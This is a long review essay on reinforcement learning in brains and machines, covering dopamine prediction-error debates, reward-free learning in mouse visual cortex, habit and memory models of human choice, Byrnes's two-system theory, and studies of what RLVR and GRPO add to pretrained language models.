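Dopamine may also help animals learn facts that have no value yet, as Tolman's rats did when they explored a maze without food. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. This weakens the argument that a brain that learns from dopamine must be learning from reward. Some of its learning may be closer to self-supervised learning.

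### Learning rates and movement

Dopamine might also control how much an animal learns without indicating what it should learn. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, followed nine thirsty mice as they learned that a tone came before sweetened water. The water always arrived, but the mice got faster at collecting it. A model that learned by adjusting its policy directly fitted their behaviour better than one that learned values. It worked best when dopamine set the size of each adjustment and a separate measure of performance set the direction.

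TD learning predicts that dopamine responses to the water should shrink as the mice come to expect it, but over 800 trials they did not shrink significantly. Joshua Dudman compares learning to steering a boat, where large corrections late on make the course worse. On his view, dopamine would eventually decline because the animal needs smaller corrections. The finding challenges TD learning but not RL in general, since adjusting a policy according to its results is also RL. The two methods could operate in different parts of the brain.

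A more radical challenge is that dopamine controls movement and has little to do with learning. In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) used force sensors to measure the small movements of mice whose heads were held still. Some dopamine neurons fired when the mice pushed forwards and others when they pushed backwards, even without a reward. Bakhurin and colleagues argue that force and licking fully explain the patterns that other researchers attribute to prediction errors. Using light to change dopamine activity changed the mice's movements but not their learning.

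Their measurements are a good reason to distrust older experiments that did not record such small movements. But mice push and lick more when they expect a larger reward, so dopamine could correlate with force and still signal a prediction error. Campbell and colleagues' silencing experiment partly separates the two explanations. The drug increased mouth movements after both expected and unexpected water, but raised the dopamine response only to expected water. Their mice also learned to make more facial movements after an odour paired with dopamine release, which is hard to explain if dopamine has no effect on learning.

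The analysis in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a dopamine prediction error both changes what an animal learns and directly affects how strongly it responds at the time. This seems more plausible than giving dopamine only one of these roles, since it can explain both the movement results and the learning results.

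### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Some researchers conclude that dopamine carries a TD error, others that it carries several kinds of error, and others that the TD theory is flexible enough to fit any data. The evidence for a TD error is strongest in the nucleus accumbens, although Jeong and colleagues obtained their contrary results there too. A useful experiment would lower dopamine below its normal level just after an expected reward. The animal should gradually unlearn its response if dopamine is a signed error, but should only learn less from that trial if dopamine is a learning rate. Testing the animal later, with normal dopamine and with force sensors, would show whether the change was in learning or only in movement.

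Researchers could test whether dopamine signals several kinds of error by recording it in several brain areas of the same animal while separately varying reward size, the presence of a threat and how habitual an action is. If every area computes the same reward error, an unusual action should affect dopamine only when it changes the expected reward. Results from the tail of the striatum suggest that the areas don't all compute the same error, and I think the present evidence best fits several kinds of error, including a TD error for reward.

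The complaint about flexibility is partly about scientific method. Namboodiri told The Transmitter that the theory "could literally fit everything", because a theorist can choose the model's inputs after seeing the data. Joe Paton of the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme said his group could explain most of the 11 ANCCR results with TD models. Namboodiri replied that no single version explains all the known results. In a fair test, each side would use data from one task to fix one model, including its states and learning rates. Both models would then have to predict the sugar-water, virtual-reality and trial-spacing results in the same mice.

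## What reward learning leaves unexplained in animals and people

Even if some dopamine neurons compute a TD error, animals may learn most of what they know in other ways. Tolman could only infer from his rats' later behaviour that they had learned a maze before it held any food. Neuroscientists can now watch tens of thousands of neurons change while an animal learns, and psychologists can test their models on hundreds of thousands of human choices. Recent studies of both kinds suggest that other processes produce some of the learning that had been attributed to RL.

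### Learning to see without reward

*Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the visual cortex of mice needs rewards to learn. The mice ran through virtual corridors with different natural textures on the walls, such as leaves or circles. One group was thirsty and could get water in only one of the corridors. After about two weeks, these mice licked in that corridor before the water came. A second group ran through the same corridors for a similar time but never got water there. A third group saw only striped gratings, as a control for the effect of running in virtual reality without the textures.

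Zhong and colleagues recorded between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at a time. They measured how well each neuron distinguished the two corridors by dividing the difference between its average responses by the average of its two standard deviations. For example, a neuron that averages 5 in one corridor and 4 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2 in both, scores 0.5. They counted a neuron as selective if it scored at least 0.3 in either direction.

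After training, many more neurons were selective in the medial visual areas, which lie towards the middle of the brain. The increase was similar whether or not the mice had received water as a reward, but it did not occur in mice that saw gratings. Visual experience, rather than reward, had therefore changed the neurons.

The team also tested a finer distinction by adding a corridor that showed a different part of the leaf photograph and never gave water. The thirsty mice licked there at first, then learned to stop, while their neural responses to the two leaf pictures became more distinct. The same neural change occurred in the unrewarded mice, for which neither picture had ever predicted anything, so the missing water probably did not cause it.

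Reward did affect the anterior visual areas, nearer the front of the brain. In the thirsty mice only, some neurons there became more active in the rewarded corridor, starting several seconds before the first lick, and their activity dropped when the water arrived. This pattern looks like a prediction of reward, so the mice probably learned from reward as well, but in a different part of the visual cortex.

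Zhong and colleagues then tested whether unrewarded experience is useful, much as pretraining is for a language model. Eleven mice ran for ten days through the textured corridors without reward, seven ran through corridors with gratings, and five did neither. All then trained for five days with water in one corridor. On the first day they had to lick for the water, only the mice that already knew the textures learned to tell the corridors apart. By the fifth day all three groups did well, so the earlier experience made learning faster but did not clearly improve the final result. *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning* (2024) reports a similar benefit in mice that had heard sounds before they had to sort them into categories. The benefit was the same whether the mice heard the sounds before training or between sessions.

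The main comparison of neurons involved only four rewarded and nine unrewarded mice, and every task required telling textures apart. The results do not show that brain areas that plan or control movement also learn without reward. A defender of RL could add that new sights may be rewarding in themselves, as they are for an agent with a curiosity bonus. But a general reward for novelty would contain very little information about how thousands of neurons should separate one leaf picture from another, much less than the pictures themselves contain.

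### How memory and habit can imitate RL

RL is a more natural theory of choosing actions than of seeing, but even simple choices that psychologists had explained with RL may have another explanation. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) re-analysed seven data sets with 594 participants, including children and people with schizophrenia. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each picture, such as a cat or a cow. In most experiments, the computer truthfully told them after each press whether they were right. They learned two pictures almost immediately but took much longer to learn six, and this slow improvement looked like RL.

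With three keys, people can make two different mistakes on each picture. Suppose key 1 is correct for the cat, and someone has pressed key 2 three times and key 3 once. An RL learner would have lowered the value of key 2 more than that of key 3, so its next mistake should more often be key 3. When there were few pictures, people did avoid their earlier mistakes. With six pictures, they showed no sign of doing so in four of the five data sets that included blocks of that size. In two data sets, late in learning, people mostly repeated the mistakes they had already made more often. Models that combined working memory with RL could not reproduce this pattern, even if their RL part ignored mistakes entirely.

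Collins replaced the RL part with a habit. Each time someone presses a key in response to a picture, the habit linking the two gets stronger, whether or not the press was correct:

new strength = old strength + learning rate × (1 − old strength)

The RL rule for the same task is almost identical:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

A correct press earns a reward of 1, which makes the two formulas the same. They differ only after a mistake, when the reward is 0. The table shows one person learning the key for the cat. The learning rate is 0.1, and every key starts at one third. The person tries key 2, remembers that it was wrong, and then finds that key 1 is right.

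| Press | Result | Habit, key 1 | Habit, key 2 | RL value, key 1 | RL value, key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key 2 | Wrong | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Key 1 | Correct | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Key 1 | Correct | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Key 1 | Correct | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Key 1 | Correct | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

The habit favours the wrong key at first and comes to favour the right one only because working memory keeps leading the person to press it. By the end, the habit ranks the two keys as RL would. With six pictures to learn, the person may have forgotten the first result by the time the cat appears again, and may press key 2 a second time. The habit for key 2 would then rise to 0.46, while the key's RL value would fall to 0.27. Because the habit strengthens even after a wrong press, the model produces repeated mistakes when memory is overloaded.

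Collins also simulated a choice between two options that paid out with different probabilities. The habit alone did no better than chance, whatever the probabilities. When working memory had half the influence over each choice, the habit developed preferences much like those of an RL learner. Many laboratory tasks offer only two options, so experimenters cannot compare one wrong choice with another. Earlier studies could therefore have mistaken memory and habit for RL.

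This does not prove that people lack an RL process. A model with memory, habit and RL also reproduced the pattern of mistakes, although it did not fit the data better than memory and habit alone. RL is good at averaging over many rewards, but truthful feedback leaves little need for that. Collins therefore tested 34 people in a task where the correct key was rewarded only 92% or 77% of the time, depending on the block, and the habit model again fit better. The dopamine signal that strengthens repeated actions in the tail of the mouse striatum is a plausible biological basis for such a habit, though in mice it works alongside a reward error.

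*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (2026) provides evidence that people do some automatic learning from reward, even if Collins's task did not reveal it. Its participants came to value features of their actions that did not predict reward, even after clear instructions, and this cost them money. A habit that ignores outcomes cannot easily explain this, because the participants were responding to rewards but crediting them to the wrong features. Deliberate use of working memory is not a good explanation either, since the effect was stronger in people with less working memory.

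Psychologists often test for habits by checking whether people keep working for a food they no longer want. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) reports several failed attempts to replicate the first finding that long practice makes people more habitual in this test. It suggests that some apparent habits were artefacts of how experimenters tried to make the food less attractive. Collins's model does not depend on this test, but its "habit" is a mathematical rule that fits people's choices, and nobody has shown that it is the same as an everyday habit.

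### What a running average misses

*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) used a more general method and a larger data set, with 617,871 choices by 862 people. Each person chose repeatedly among four options, each worth between 1 and 100 points. The values drifted, so people had to keep learning.

The researchers first looked for the best conventional RL model among dozens of variants. The best one kept a running estimate of each option's value, let the estimates for unchosen options fade, and tended somewhat to repeat the last choice. They then replaced its equations with small neural networks, which could learn any rule for updating the estimates from the same information. In later models, they gave the networks more information. They trained each model on most of the participants and tested how well it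 predicted the choices of the others.

| Model | Information it could use | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best conventional RL | The latest reward and the running estimate for that option | 60.6% |
| RL with flexible rules | The same | 60.8% |
| Context model | Also the running estimates for the other options | 65.4% |
| Memory model | A flexible memory of earlier rewards and choices | 68.3% |
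| Unrestricted network | Everything, in any combination | 68.3% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Flexible rules made almost no difference, and the networks learned something very close to the conventional equations. The RL model's weakness was therefore its memory rather than its equations, because it kept only a single running estimate for each option.

People respond to trends in reward that a running average can miss. Suppose one option gives 40 points and then 60, and another gives 80 and then 60. If both estimates start at 50 and the learning rate is 0.5, the first option ends at 52.5 and the second at 62.5. A learner that uses running averages will prefer the second, because the old 80 is still raising its estimate. People were more likely to stay with an option whose reward had just risen, as if they expected the rise to continue. They also often tried all four options in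 turn before settling on one again. The memory model reproduced both tendencies, partly because it tracked recent rewards separately from how high rewards had been across the whole task.

The memory model still includes reward, since larger rewards make people more likely to repeat a choice, but it does not use prediction errors to correct an estimate gradually. An RL agent whose state included a record of past rewards might behave similarly, so the result rules out a popular family of simple RL models but not every possible one. Eckstein and colleagues also fitted one model to everybody. Part of the networks' advantage could therefore come from distinguishing kinds of people rather than tracking how each person learns, although further analyses suggest that this does not explain the main results. Nathaniel Daw, a co-author, still defends reward prediction errors as an account of dopamine,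 so the criticism does not come from an opponent of RL.

### Byrnes's two systems

Steven Byrnes, who argued that a bird needs separate rewards for singing and for choosing to practise, accepts that the brain learns a great deal by prediction but still thinks it does RL. In part 6 of his series *Intro to brain like AGI safety*, he divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, starts life producing nothing useful and learns from experience. The steering system, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely inborn. It has its own senses for things like pain, hunger and taste, and it supplies the rewards.

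Suppose someone thinks of going to the gym. In Byrnes's account, the cortex produces this thought, and circuits that he calls Thought Assessors predict how the steering system will react. There may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits, mostly in the striatum. One might predict a sweet taste, another goosebumps, and another whether the thought is good overall. The steering system combines their predictions with its own information and rates the thought. A thought rated good persists and can start to control the body, while one rated bad is replaced by another, such as going to a café. Over time, the cortex learns to produce thoughts that get better ratings.

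Any inborn source of rewards would need a way to respond to learned concepts, and the assessors provide one. As Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains, someone may feel ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, but no inborn circuit can contain the concept of a scientist, because genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent it. An assessor can learn which patterns in the cortex usually come before a particular inborn reaction, and so connect that reaction to a concept that evolution never anticipated.

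In this account, learning to predict the senses determines which thoughts are possible, and RL guides the choice among them. For example, a person sitting at a desk in Boston cannot believe that they are diving off Madagascar, but RL guides whether they stand up, recall a memory or make a plan.

Some evidence supports the division. Asterisk cites a 2023 study which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if the detailed innate instructions were there and the cortex were left to learn. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird, so the brain can calculate a reward from something it has learned. But Asterisk's sympathetic essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details", and Byrnes presents it as his current belief, not a consensus.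 In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he expects opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who think that the cortex contains specialised inborn abilities. The results of Zhong and colleagues fit Byrnes's view of the cortex but do not test the rest of his theory.

Byrnes argues that the learning system would have no purpose without the steering system. He compares the learning system to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it. If MuZero's reward were always 0, it would act randomly forever. Similarly, a cortex without a steering system could build a model of the world but would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

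This is a good argument that reward is necessary for purposeful behaviour, but it does not show that reward is the source of intelligence. Removing the world model would do just as much damage, as Loosemore's example of the college student illustrates. On Byrnes's account, most of what a person knows about the world comes from prediction, and calling RL "the basis of intelligence" overstates its role.

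But RL does more than supply motivation, because an animal's choices determine what it gets to learn about. Zhong and colleagues put their mice in front of the textures, whereas a wild mouse has to decide where to go and what to look at. Byrnes suspects that an artificial learner would also need some built-in curiosity, at least early in its training. Reward also guides thinking, if he is right that the brain keeps or discards thoughts according to their value.

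Silver and colleagues could reply that natural selection, which they are willing to count as maximising a reward, produced the predictive cortex too. But an engineer cannot wait for evolution and would have to build in the prediction. Byrnes uses "RL" loosely to mean that people learn from consequences, as in Thorndike's law of effect, and use a model to plan. He doubts that the brain's algorithms would count as RL by textbook standards, partly because the brain's rewards depend on what the animal is thinking as well as on its situation and actions.

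### Six experts' estimates

In January 2026, six researchers who had taken part in a series called the RL Debates met for a final session, organised by Hadi Vafaii at the University of California, Berkeley. Vafaii asked them how much of biological behaviour RL can explain and how useful it is for building artificial agents. The organisers' summary, published by SensorimotorAI (2026), reports these answers:

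| Panellist | Share of biological behaviour | Usefulness in engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Lowet | 10–20% | 90% on tasks with checkable answers, including 50% from pretraining |
| Anne Collins | 10–20% | About 30% |
| Niels Leadholm | 20% | No figure reported |
| Tom Ringstrom | 20–30% | About 80% for robotics, about 10% for general intelligence |
| Eli Sennesh | 10% | 80% on a broad definition of RL, much less on his own |
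| Fritz Sommer | 10% | "Higher than 10%" |

These are guesses by six people, and there is no agreed way to measure what they were estimating. A percentage of behaviour could refer to time, to the number of different abilities, or to how well a model predicts choices. The choice of measure matters a lot. In Eckstein and colleagues' results, the best conventional RL model predicted choices 35.6 percentage points better than guessing, and the best model of any kind was 43.3 points better. Simple RL therefore achieved about 82% of the best model's improvement over guessing, although some of this came from the RL model's tendency to repeat choices. The figure is so high because the task consisted entirely of choosing between rewards. It would probably be much lower for walking or reading, but nobody has calculated it for behaviour as a whole.

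Lowet supported RL in the debates, but his estimate for biology was low. He pointed out that the basal ganglia, the brain structures most associated with RL, make up only 1.5% of the human brain by volume. He also said that reward maximisation is a poor description of perception, language and much ordinary movement: "I'm not always practicing my tennis serve. Sometimes I'm just walking." The second argument is better, because a small structure can influence the whole brain. In Byrnes's theory, for example, the small steering system is the source of every reward.

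SensorimotorAI's *RL Debates 5* (2025) summarises an earlier session at which Collins presented her model of memory and habit. At the final session she warned that engineers, psychologists and neuroscientists mean different things by "RL". Sennesh, for example, changed his answer about engineering to 80% only after Vafaii persuaded him to count a common way of fine-tuning language models as RL. Leadholm thought that mammalian behaviour is based on learning structured models of the world through movement and the senses, without reward.

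The engineering estimates also vary widely because they rest on different ideas of what counts as RL's own contribution. Lowet argued that if a pretrained model can solve a problem occasionally, and a program can check the answer, RL can make the model succeed almost every time. Collins replied that every successful application she had seen depended on engineers adding a great deal of structure. Sommer thought the figures for engineering look high because engineers choose narrow tasks with clear rewards. Such tasks do favour RL, but a method that works only on them can still be very valuable if enough important work takes that form.

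The panellists found it hardest to explain where goals come from. Ringstrom said RL had no chance of explaining how someone decides to move to a new city and start a new career. Sennesh complained that experiments usually avoid the question. A researcher who trains a monkey to look left or right for juice has already chosen the monkey's goal, and tends to dismiss anything else it does as misbehaviour. Lowet agreed that this was a problem but said nobody had devised an experiment to study it in animals.

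In an exercise at the end of the session, five of the panellists designed an agent to survive on Mars, each adding one component. They chose a way to keep future options open, limits on the agent's resources, sensors for its own temperature and battery, an ability to reason about time, and a good simulation to train in. According to SensorimotorAI, the agent would survive without knowing what to do, and it was closer to an animal regulating its body than to a reward maximiser.

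Byrnes's theory offers a possible answer to Ringstrom. Someone may imagine life in the new city, predict more money, friends or respect there, and keep returning to the idea because inborn drives make those predictions attractive. The move then becomes a goal, although the person has never been rewarded for moving. If people form goals this way, zero is too low an estimate for RL. But the explanation relies on a rich model of the world to produce the idea, and it is as untested as Ringstrom's claim that RL cannot explain the decision.

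## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained language model

Researchers can measure what RL adds to a language model by testing a copy saved before RL against the version that RL produces, which is impossible with a person who has learned from reward. Two findings from these tests seem to conflict. RL makes a model much more likely to answer correctly on its first try, but it often lets the model solve few problems that the original could never have solved.

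### Learning from checked answers

In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a fixed function that compares the model's answer with a known one, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains. Developers therefore don't need to train a second model to judge answers, unlike when the reward comes from human preferences. In programming, the check is usually a set of tests that the code must pass.

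The most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often eight, to the same problem. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm works out each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group.
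4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

The formula for the advantage is

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The group mean serves as a value function because it estimates the expected reward on this problem. The advantage is therefore a kind of reward prediction error, rescaled by how much the rewards vary.

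If one answer out of eight is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right answer then has an advantage of 0.875 ÷ 0.33, or about +2.65, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.38. The table shows how these numbers change with the number of right answers.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
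|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None to score |

A rare success has a large effect, but when every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens on exactly the problems beyond the model's present ability. A model that is right 1% of the time gets at least one right answer in only about 8% of its groups of eight answers. The same difficulty stopped random players of Montezuma's Revenge from learning. Pretraining makes it manageable because a pretrained model already gets some answers right.

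GRPO also assigns credit crudely. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes that every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. If a correct solution includes unnecessary steps, the algorithm reinforces those too. Training can still work because, over many answers, useful steps should appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

### What pass@k measures

The usual test score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. To find out what a model can do at all, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, then

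pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 1%. Its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. If RL raises the success rate to 50%, pass@1 becomes 50 times higher, but even before RL, someone who sampled 256 answers and checked them would very likely have found a correct one.

RL can even raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. The table shows a hypothetical test with two problems.

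| Model | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After RL that helps on both | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| After RL that helps on only one | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

A user who asks each question once would much prefer either RL-trained model to the original. But a mathematician with a proof checker and plenty of computing power might prefer the original to the last RL-trained model.

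### The case that reinforcement learning adds nothing new

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the present dispute by comparing pass@k before and after RLVR. It tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better when k was small, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, their base models caught up and usually overtook them.

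In one run, they used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model called Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 821 competition problems that were not in its training data:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the base model solved 23 after many tries. The RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. To check whether the base model was just guessing, they read its reasoning on the hardest problems. In five of the six AIME cases they could judge clearly, at least one of its solutions was valid. Programming results followed the same pattern, and code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

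Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits what the trained model can do. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, improved results at every k. The paper was influential and was a runner-up for best paper at the NeurIPS conference.

The evidence that RL fails to widen a model's abilities is stronger than the evidence that it narrows them. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on the same 821 problems using pass@256, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 tries. Three scored slightly above the base model and three slightly below. Giving the model 32 tries at each training problem instead of 8 helped slightly, but the researchers left open whether RL on a much larger scale would eventually overtake the base model.

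### Building long solutions from short steps

When a problem takes several steps, improvements in each step compound. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If RL raises its success on each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7^5, or about 17%. The model can now sometimes solve a problem that it almost always failed, without having learned any new kind of step.

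Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea with four invented algebraic systems that models could not have seen in pretraining. In one, letters stand for base-7 numbers, and the model has to combine moves forwards and backwards along a line. Another works like a Rubik's Cube. The researchers used GRPO to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on problems that combined two to five operations.

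A base model had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. Wang and colleagues found that after RL, the model solved 22.6% of them in at least one of eight tries, with an average success rate of about 60% on the ones it solved. This is good evidence that RL on easy tasks can make harder tasks practical to solve, even when the model has never earned a reward on the harder ones.

Whether the ability is new depends on how many tries the model is allowed. Wang and colleagues treat a 0.24% chance of success per try as an inability, but a model with that chance would succeed at least once in 128 tries about 27% of the time, and in 1,024 tries about 92% of the time. Yue and colleagues, who sometimes allowed 1,024 tries, would count many such problems as solvable from the start. Wang and colleagues' definition is closer to what matters to most users, since few people would read a thousand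 answers to find a correct one.

The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously done well, while Qwen models lost much less. GRPO raises the average reward, and it can do that by improving many skills while making a few worse.

### Adding help from a teacher

Since a group of wrong answers provides no signal, one remedy is to help the model to its first success. Cai and colleagues tried this with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They let each model try every training problem up to 256 times to find the limit of its ability. They then chose ten problems it solved only after more than 32 tries and ten it could not quite solve, and trained it to imitate a teacher's worked solutions to them. After that, they ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They went through this cycle three times.

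On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems, the method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 tries, counting each model's failures separately. The method made 226 of these solvable, but the total fell only to 350, so the models must also have failed 38 problems that they could solve before.

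These results show that the limit can move, but RL was only partly responsible. The teacher's solutions added outside knowledge through imitation, and the plain RLVR models had no such help. Results for plain RLVR also varied widely around the average. It cut one Llama model's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, but raised Qwen3-8B's on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly above the score of the version with a teacher.

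Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved, and tried five ways of giving it the physical setup of each problem. This help changed the model during training but did not clearly improve its results on new problems compared with plain RL. The experiment was small, so it doesn't rule out better ways of helping.

### A small number of decisions

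Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the source of RL's gain within individual answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated answers with the base model, but substituted the RL-trained model's preferred next token wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions.

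The combination scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL. Starting the base model's answer with "Alright", as the RL-trained model usually did, alone recovered 35% of the gain, but the later choices mattered more. In one successful answer, the base model had just added up a total and was about to move on, but the word "Wait", borrowed from the RL-trained model, led it to check whether it had counted anything twice.

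Reflective words such as "Wait" did not produce the benefit on their own. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its score fell to 4.5%. About three quarters of the text changes they examined in successful answers were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% involved openings, pauses or similar reflective words. RL had apparently taught the model when changing direction would help, which a simple rule could not reproduce.

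The decisions are "few" only relative to the length of the answer. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 borrowed tokens per answer. Each borrowed token also affects what the base model writes next. The combined answers were almost twice as long as the base model's own, so a small share of the tokens changed how the whole solution developed.

With 256 tries, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the RL-trained model solved 61.4%, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination solved 67.5%. Its lead over the RL-trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is less certain. The result suggests that a system can benefit from RL's useful decisions without losing all of the variety that RL usually removes. Because the combination is a third system that uses both models at every step, Zhang and colleagues avoid claiming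 that RL created reasoning the base model could never have produced.

### Why the studies disagree

Task choice explains part of the disagreement. Before RL, the Qwen model in Yue and colleagues' study could already solve 96.2% of MATH500 problems at least once in 256 attempts, which left RL almost no room to add solvable problems. Wang and colleagues used unfamiliar algebra problems, which base models often failed completely, though they could learn the individual operations. The choice of training problems also matters, because RL on problems a model can already solve mostly makes it more reliable, while a mixture of easy steps and problems just within reach gives it a way to progress.

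Training length has a less predictable effect. In Yue and colleagues' longest run, pass@256 fell as training continued, but Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that prolonged RL can expand the set of problems a model solves. Yang compared 20 publicly released RL models with their base models and found almost no relationship between the number of training steps and the number of newly solvable problems. Long training on the same narrow set of problems may well reduce variety, while long training on new and suitably difficult problems could add abilities, so the number of steps alone doesn't predict the effect.

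The sampling budget has two parts, the number of tries and the length of each try. Whether a 0.24% chance of success counts as an ability depends on the number of tries. The length limit also affects the score, because a model that runs out of tokens before giving an answer scores 0 on that try, even if its reasoning was correct up to that point. Suppose a base model finishes half its answers within the limit and 60% of the finished ones are right. It scores 30%. If RL trains it to write shorter answers, so that it finishes 90% of them with the same accuracy, it scores 54% without getting better at mathematics.

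Yang's comparison separates these effects. The 20 models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all started from base models that already produced long reasoning. With limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in score. On one set of problems where the RL-trained models did better at the 4,000-token limit, they scored 68% and the base models 44%. At 64,000 tokens, the base models scored 80%.

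The token limit may also have affected Cai and colleagues' results. One of their base models, which DeepSeek distilled from its R1 reasoning model, scored 0% on AIME 2024 on the first try. That is surprisingly low for a model built to reason at length about mathematics, and it could mean that the limit cut many answers short. If so, part of the apparent expansion of ability came from the model learning to finish its answers within the limit.

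When base models had enough tokens to finish their answers, RL mostly made them more reliable. Yang found this in all 16 of the released models whose base versions usually finished within the training limit. Problems that the base model got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score on any of the four test sets, after subtracting the reverse cases. This is surprisingly small, because a model can fail eight times on a problem it is able to solve. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model had solved, and just five held up as real gains after more tries and closer reading.

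Yang's results are the best evidence that ordinary RLVR rarely adds new solutions to the models that people can download and test, but experiments by Wang and colleagues show one way it can. The largest model in these studies had 32 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot examine the leading companies' models and training runs in this way.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a low ceiling on what RL-trained models can achieve, which one might expect if RL could only refine what a base model already does. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. Whether they can had been an open question for roughly 90 years. An internal OpenAI system produced the proof, and OpenAI published a computer-checked version in Lean.

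In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as the hardest problems in a large class. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Such a construction is hard to describe as a repetition of something from the training data.

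A commenter on *Sparks of RSI?*, a 2026 forum post about self-improvement, had argued from earlier, smaller results of this kind that RLVR is "more than mere elicitation". The commenter also warned that models' abilities are uneven, which makes the models less useful than their best results suggest. The later proofs strengthen the argument about RLVR, but they do not show what RL itself contributed.

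The Navier–Stokes proof also depended on search. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that is about a hundred years of agent time. A search on this scale can make a rare success likely, which is the effect pass@k measures. Pretraining contributed too, by giving the system its knowledge of existing mathematics.

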